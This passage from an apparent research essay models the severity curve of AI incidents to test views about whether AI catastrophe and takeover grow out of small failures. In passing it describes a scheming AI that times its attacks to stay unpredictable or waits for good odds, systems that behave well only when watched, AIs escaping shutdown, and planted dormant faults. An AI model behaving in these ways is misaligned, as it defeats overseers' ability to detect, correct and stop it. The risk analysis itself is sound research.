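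Most of these distortions make the tail look heavier, but hidden losses and diffuse harms make it look lighter. The size of each effect is unknown, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. An analyst could correct for some of them, but only with information the databases don't yet collect.

### What a database would need to record

New reporting laws will help less than they might. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York cover only a few leading developers and the gravest events. Reports under these laws could improve the top of the curve, if researchers were allowed to see them, but not the part below it. To fit a severity curve, analysts would need at least the following for each incident:

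- The harm in natural units, such as deaths, injuries, dollars lost and people affected, each with a range when the figure is uncertain. "None" and "unknown" need separate codes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends established injury scales such as KABCO, which American police use for road crashes. These would make ratings more consistent, but they are still ranked levels.
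- A fixed rule for what counts as one event, the number of separate harms in each entry, and an identifier shared between databases. With shared identifiers, analysts could use the overlap between databases to estimate how many incidents of each size all of them miss. The estimate would probably be too low, because the databases draw on many of the same news stories.
- The kind of event, with separate codes for misuse, accidental malfunction and deliberate action by an AI system against its operators' intentions.
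- The model and version involved, so that analysts can group failures with a shared cause, as Henderson and colleagues did for cyber losses. This is often unavailable at present. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.
- The date when the harm began, the date of the first report and the date of the latest estimate of the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the database's own date for 865 of their 1,901 incidents because the records gave no start date. Estimates for recent incidents may also be too low, since lawsuits and investigations can take years to establish the full cost.
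- How the incident came to light, whether through the press, a court, a regulator, an insurer or the company itself, and the smallest harm that source would normally report. Without this, nobody can estimate $r$ or tell where the record becomes complete.
- The amount of use during the same period, such as miles driven or tasks completed. The shape of the curve doesn't require this, but an estimate of how often to expect a large event does.
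- What ended the harm, and whether people could still have stopped it if it had continued. Two incidents with equal losses can differ on this, and it is the only item on the list that bears directly on the threshold view.

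## How much evidence would separate the views

Analysts would struggle to tell the three views apart even if a database recorded everything on that list, missed no incidents and gave every loss in exact dollars. The views differ most about events that are very rare or have never happened.

### A trillion-dollar loss on a perfect record

Take an invented world in which 100 AI incidents a year each cost at least \$1 million, and losses follow an unbroken power law with $\mu = 0.74$, the exponent from the cyber insurance claims. A \$1 trillion loss is a million times the minimum, so the expected number per year is

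$$100 \times \left(10^6\right)^{-0.74} = 100 \times 10^{-4.44} \approx 0.0036,$$

or one about every 275 years.

An analyst would have to estimate the exponent, with a standard error of about $\mu/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows the range within two standard errors of 0.74, which covers the true value about 95% of the time.

| Incidents used | Years of records | Range for $\mu$ | Years between \$1 trillion losses |
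|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.59 to 0.89 | 36 to 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 140 to 530 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 220 to 340 |

With one year of records, the chance of a trillion-dollar loss in the next decade could be anywhere from 0.5% to 24%. The central estimate of one such loss every 275 years also understates the risk because, as with the cyber return periods, the possibility of a short wait raises the average chance more than the possibility of a long wait lowers it. If the error in $\mu$ follows a bell curve, the average chance is about 0.6% a year, or once in 163 years.

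All of these figures assume a power law. The lognormal that matches the power law over the first tenfold rise in size makes a millionfold event about 35 times rarer, or once in 9,700 years here. If the lognormal were the true curve, it would take about 1,300 incidents, or 13 years of perfect records, before the evidence reached 20 to 1 in its favour on average.

### What 1,500 quiet incidents rule out

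After 15 years the database holds 1,500 incidents, roughly as many as the AI Incident Database held in mid-2026, though many of the real ones cost far less than \$1 million. Suppose none of the 1,500 was a catastrophe, meaning a loss of \$1 trillion or more. If each incident has a chance $q$ of becoming one, the chance of $n$ quiet incidents in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $q$ that the record can't reject at 95% confidence:

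$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 1,500 incidents, the limit is 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

If the curve is unbroken, the chance that an incident is a catastrophe is 1 in 27,500, far below the limit. A separate source that causes a catastrophe in 1 incident in 1,000 would also be below the limit, and there is a 22% chance that it would cause none in all 1,500 incidents. But at 100 incidents a year, that source would cause a catastrophe about once a decade.

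The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the quiet record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it measures how far the record should shift someone's belief between them. A quiet record has a probability of 95% under the unbroken curve and 22% under the separate source, so the ratio is about 4.2. Someone who started with even odds would now give the unbroken curve 81% and the separate source 19%. They should still put the chance of a catastrophe at about 2% a year, and nearly 90% of that comes from the separate source, even though they think it is the less likely hypothesis.

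The next table compares four hypotheses, each with a starting weight of 25%. In the version with a break, a tenth of the losses that reach \$10 billion grow to \$1 trillion or more, and the rest follow the original curve.

| Hypothesis | Chance of catastrophe per incident | Chance of 1,500 quiet incidents | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken curve | 1 in 27,500 | 95% | 32% |
| Curve that breaks at \$10 billion | 1 in 7,000 | 81% | 27% |
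| Separate source, already active | 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 7% |
| Separate source that needs more capable AI | none so far | 100% | 34% |

Most defenders of the gap view hold something like the last hypothesis, and the quiet record slightly supports it. The record would give exactly as much support to the belief that AI will never attempt a takeover.

### The middle of the curve

Mid-sized incidents provide more evidence. If the curve is unbroken, about nine of the 1,500 incidents should cost \$1 billion or more, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 8,400. The simplest gap view predicts none. Even 500 incidents (five years of records) without a billion-dollar loss would favour that view over the unbroken curve by 20 to 1.

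Finding no incidents of intermediate severity would not show that a takeover lies beyond that range, because a severity curve with a cutoff could also produce none. Finding many might not refute the gap view either, since only deliberate acts by AI systems count against it. If only five of the 100 incidents each year involved an AI system deliberately acting against its operators, the same test would take a century.

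The threshold view is harder still to test. In the invented record, a loss reaches \$10 billion about once in nine years. The chance that such a loss grows to \$1 trillion is 3% on the unbroken curve and 13% on the curve with a break. A loss that reaches \$1 trillion therefore favours the break by about 4 to 1, but one that stops short favours the unbroken curve by only 1.1 to 1. Favouring the unbroken curve by 20 to 1 would take about 28 losses that stop short, or roughly 260 years of records. Only the extreme version, in which every loss that reaches \$10 billion grows to \$1 trillion, is easy to refute, because a single loss that stops short is enough.

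### A curve that moves

These calculations assume that the curve doesn't change for decades, which is unlikely while AI systems gain new abilities and access. Suppose the money at stake in every deployment doubles each year. Every loss then doubles too, and the chance of a loss above \$1 trillion rises by a factor of $2^{0.74} \approx 1.67$ a year. After five years, the expected wait for such a loss has fallen from 275 years to 21. Starting from today, there is an even chance of one within nine years, compared with 190 years if the curve doesn't change.

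Analysts could at least see this kind of change, because the number of incidents above \$1 million would grow just as fast, from 100 to about 1,300 a year after five years. They wouldn't need to know whether incidents had become larger or more numerous, since on a pure power law both changes multiply the count at every size by the same factor.

A change in the exponent is much easier to miss. If $\mu$ fell from 0.74 to 0.64, trillion-dollar losses would come once in 69 years, with no change in the total number of incidents. Analysts would need about 750 incidents from before the fall and 750 from after it, or seven and a half years of records on each side, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double about 22 times in seven and a half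 years, and the oldest incidents would come from systems nobody used any more.

Using only recent incidents reduces this problem but leaves less data, which makes the estimate of $\mu$ less precise. Neither the full record nor the recent part includes failures that become possible only when companies give agents new kinds of access, such as the ability to make payments or change live software.

### No survivors to record an extinction

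If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record people can read contains no human extinction, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that past frequencies therefore understate the risk of events that could wipe out humanity.

Ćirković and his co-authors give the example of a giant volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in some period, which humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Half of all possible histories then have no eruption, 5% have an eruption with survivors, and 45% end in extinction. Survivors find an eruption in 5 of every 55 histories, or about 9%, so the true chance is 5.5 times higher than they would estimate from their records. This factor grows as the event becomes less survivable. For events certain to kill everyone, they conclude that people "should have no confidence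 in historically based probability estimates."

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors tend to find unusually few eruptions, but argues that their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

A numerical example illustrates the cancellation. Suppose two kinds of planet are equally common. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on dangerous planets and 1 in 11 on quiet ones. Every eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The people on one planet have lived through 11 periods and find traces of one eruption.

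- Surviving 11 periods is about 281 times more likely on a quiet planet.
- Among planets with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely on a dangerous planet, because survivors on quiet planets usually find none.
- Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 that the planet is quiet.

An observer on Mars, who would have existed regardless of any eruptions, would calculate the same 72 to 1 from the same facts. The observed frequency of one eruption in 11 periods is therefore a sensible guide. Thomas's argument seems right, although he expects some people to dispute one step. He rejects the idea, found in some theories of how people should reason about their own existence, that the number of observers in a world counts as evidence in ordinary judgements of chance.

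The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes. Ćirković and his co-authors concentrate on natural hazards, which have records going back millions of years. Even on Thomas's account, human survival is evidence only about the AI systems that have existed so far. For asteroids, scientists can in principle also check craters on the Moon, a record that extinction on Earth would not affect, but AI has no second record of that kind. The anthropic shadow also covers only extinction, since survivors of a takeover could still record it.

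### Distributions borrowed from other systems

Because the record offers so little evidence, analysts use several substitutes, each of which builds in an assumption about the tail. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* borrows failure data from older machines in two ways. The first assumes that the AI system fails as the old system did and refits the curve as AI data arrive, which amounts to the one-process view until the data contradict it. The second, used for the warehouse robot, adds a small share of extreme failures to the old curve. This assumes a mixture, which suits the gap view best but can also approximate a break.

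Perrier applies the mixture to an invented delivery business that replaces its demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery with AI. Whether AI makes moderately bad outcomes less common depends on how the analyst models the business. In a simulation that links the three steps through correlations, the chance of a total cost above 30 units falls from 17% to 5%, while the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 50 to 63. In another, where each step can pass from normal operation into minor or major failure, moderately bad outcomes also become more common, and the chance of a cost above 100 units rises from 4% to 11%.

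The extreme part is also easy to get wrong when an analyst has no data to check it against. In Perrier's treatment of forecasting, the added errors average only 3.7 points, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The added errors are therefore usually the smaller ones, although Perrier describes them as large compared with ordinary errors.

Perrier puts the share of extreme failures at about 2%. By the rule of three, 150 runs without an extreme failure would be enough to reject a share that high. Rejecting a share of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such runs, so the data might not overturn the expert's first guess about rare catastrophes for a long time.

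### Scenarios with a price

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from imagined events. They base their method on an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Analysts would then add these expected losses to those from events that have already happened. They aim to avoid what Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

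For example, suppose underwriters price three scenarios (with invented numbers):

| Scenario | Annual chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment systems fail | 1 in 500 | \$200 billion | \$0.4 billion |
| Agents disable power grids | 1 in 2,000 | \$1 trillion | \$0.5 billion |
| People lose control of AI | 1 in 10,000 | \$10 trillion | \$1 billion |

An analyst who used only past events would miss all \$1.9 billion. But if the chance of losing control were really 1 in 1,000, the total would be \$10.9 billion, so the total depends mostly on this probability, which is the number underwriters know least about.

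Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters helps because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and underwriters are free to give it a very low probability. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens. In their model, the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. That seems optimistic, since underwriters who rely on the same experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

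The method estimates sudden catastrophes separately from gradual harm, so someone who holds the gap view can use it without fitting a curve from small events to large ones. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a constant, memoryless rate may suit a scheming AI, because such a system would avoid making its next act predictable from its earlier misbehaviour. But a constant rate doesn't fit an AI that waits until its odds of success are good enough, because its chance of acting would be close to zero for years and then rise.

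The mathematics also requires a finite average loss. An uncapped power law with $\mu = 0.74$ has an infinite average, so anyone using that curve for a scenario's losses would first have to choose a maximum.

### Insurers' estimates

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. According to the paper, the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. If the severity curve stayed the same, four times as many incidents would still mean four times as many catastrophes, even though each use had become safer.

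The paper's evidence for thickening tails is a series of examples, from Air Canada's refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false claims by Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. It then cites wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions. But these were not the largest losses of their years, and Zillow lost about \$304 million in 2021, before any of them. With $\mu = 0.74$, four times as many incidents would also typically make the largest about 6.5 times bigger without any change in the curve.

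The paper predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for losses up to about \$50 billion. It treats larger events, including loss of control, as a separate class that would need government support. This division is based on what insurers can afford to pay, so it is not evidence that harm grows differently above \$50 billion, even though it resembles the threshold view. On the invented curve used above, a loss of \$50 billion or more comes about once in 30 years, and the curve does not change shape at that size.

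It also warns that a disaster with about \$100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers and investors suddenly withdrew from AI. That would be closer to a real threshold, because the first loss would cause larger ones that a curve fitted only to direct damage would miss.

The paper also gives a reason to trust insurers' judgement when data are scarce. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. This is a single success, selected for a paper whose lead author works for an AI insurance company. The insurers' estimate was also easier to check than a forecast of an AI takeover, since about 1,200 reactor-years without a serious accident would have favoured the government's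 figure by 20 to 1.

For AI, the paper recommends pricing partly on how systems perform in tests, because past claims go out of date quickly. This is probably the best available way to track a changing curve, but ordinary tests mostly measure common failures. A system that behaved well whenever it expected to be watched would get a low premium, however it behaved otherwise.

### Forecasts at more than one size

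Forecasters can give a probability for a catastrophe without fitting a curve, and if they do so for several sizes of harm, their answers show which view they are assuming. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI will kill at least 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, this century. On an unbroken curve with $\mu = 0.74$ for deaths, the chance that it kills everyone should be about 5.5 times lower, or 0.7%. A forecaster who instead gives extinction a 3% chance must think that most disasters that large would kill everyone.

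These two answers can't separate the threshold view from the gap view, so the forecaster also needs a question about smaller disasters. On the same unbroken curve, a 4% chance of 800 million deaths implies nearly six AI disasters this century that each kill at least a million people. Many people who find the 4% chance plausible would probably be surprised by that number of smaller disasters. If they expect none, they are assuming a gap, or at least a much heavier tail.

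The probabilities Shah gave in 2020 fell gradually from minor damage to a failed takeover, which suggests that he expected incidents of intermediate severity. But he was ranking kinds of act rather than degrees of harm, and he gave no probability for a successful takeover. Forecasts like these can show whether a person's beliefs are consistent, but they provide little evidence about the tail itself, because forecasters have the same limited record as everyone else.

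### Observations that would favour each view

The table lists observations that would help separate the views, with a rough likelihood ratio for each. A ratio of 5 to 1 means the observation seems five times as likely under the favoured view. The first four ratios come from the calculations above. The others are judgements that readers may want to replace with their own.

| Observation | What it favours | Rough strength |
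|---|---|---|
| 500 incidents above \$1 million, none above \$1 billion | An empty middle over an unbroken curve | 20 to 1 |
| 1,500 incidents, none catastrophic | An unbroken curve over a separate source at 1 in 1,000 | 4 to 1 |
| A loss passes \$10 billion and runs on to \$1 trillion | Threshold view over one-process view | 4 to 1 |
| A loss passes \$10 billion and stops | One-process view over threshold view | 1.1 to 1 |
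| A capable AI expects people to stop it and commits a serious crime anyway | One-process view over gap view | 5 to 1 |
| Investigators trace a large failure to the same specific fault as earlier small ones | One-process view over gap view | 3 to 1 |
| Capable systems remain badly overconfident about long, unfamiliar tasks | One-process view over gap view | 2 to 1 |
| In experiments, ordinary fixes remove visible faults but leave planted, dormant ones | Gap view over one-process view | 3 to 1 |
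| Systems escape shutdown, and harm grows faster than people can contain it | Threshold view over one-process view | 10 to 1 |
| Systems escape shutdown, but harm levels off far below the maximum | One-process view over threshold view | 5 to 1 |

The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so two observations that each favor the same view by 3 to 1 together favor it by 9 to 1. Two results from the same model or the same company's tests may provide little more evidence than one, because they are not independent.

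Two of the observations in the table, overconfidence about unfamiliar tasks and the survival of dormant faults, could come from tests instead of incidents. The experiment with dormant faults would provide the stronger evidence. Researchers could run it in months and repeat it on each new generation of models, so its results would stay current, unlike a ten-year incident record.
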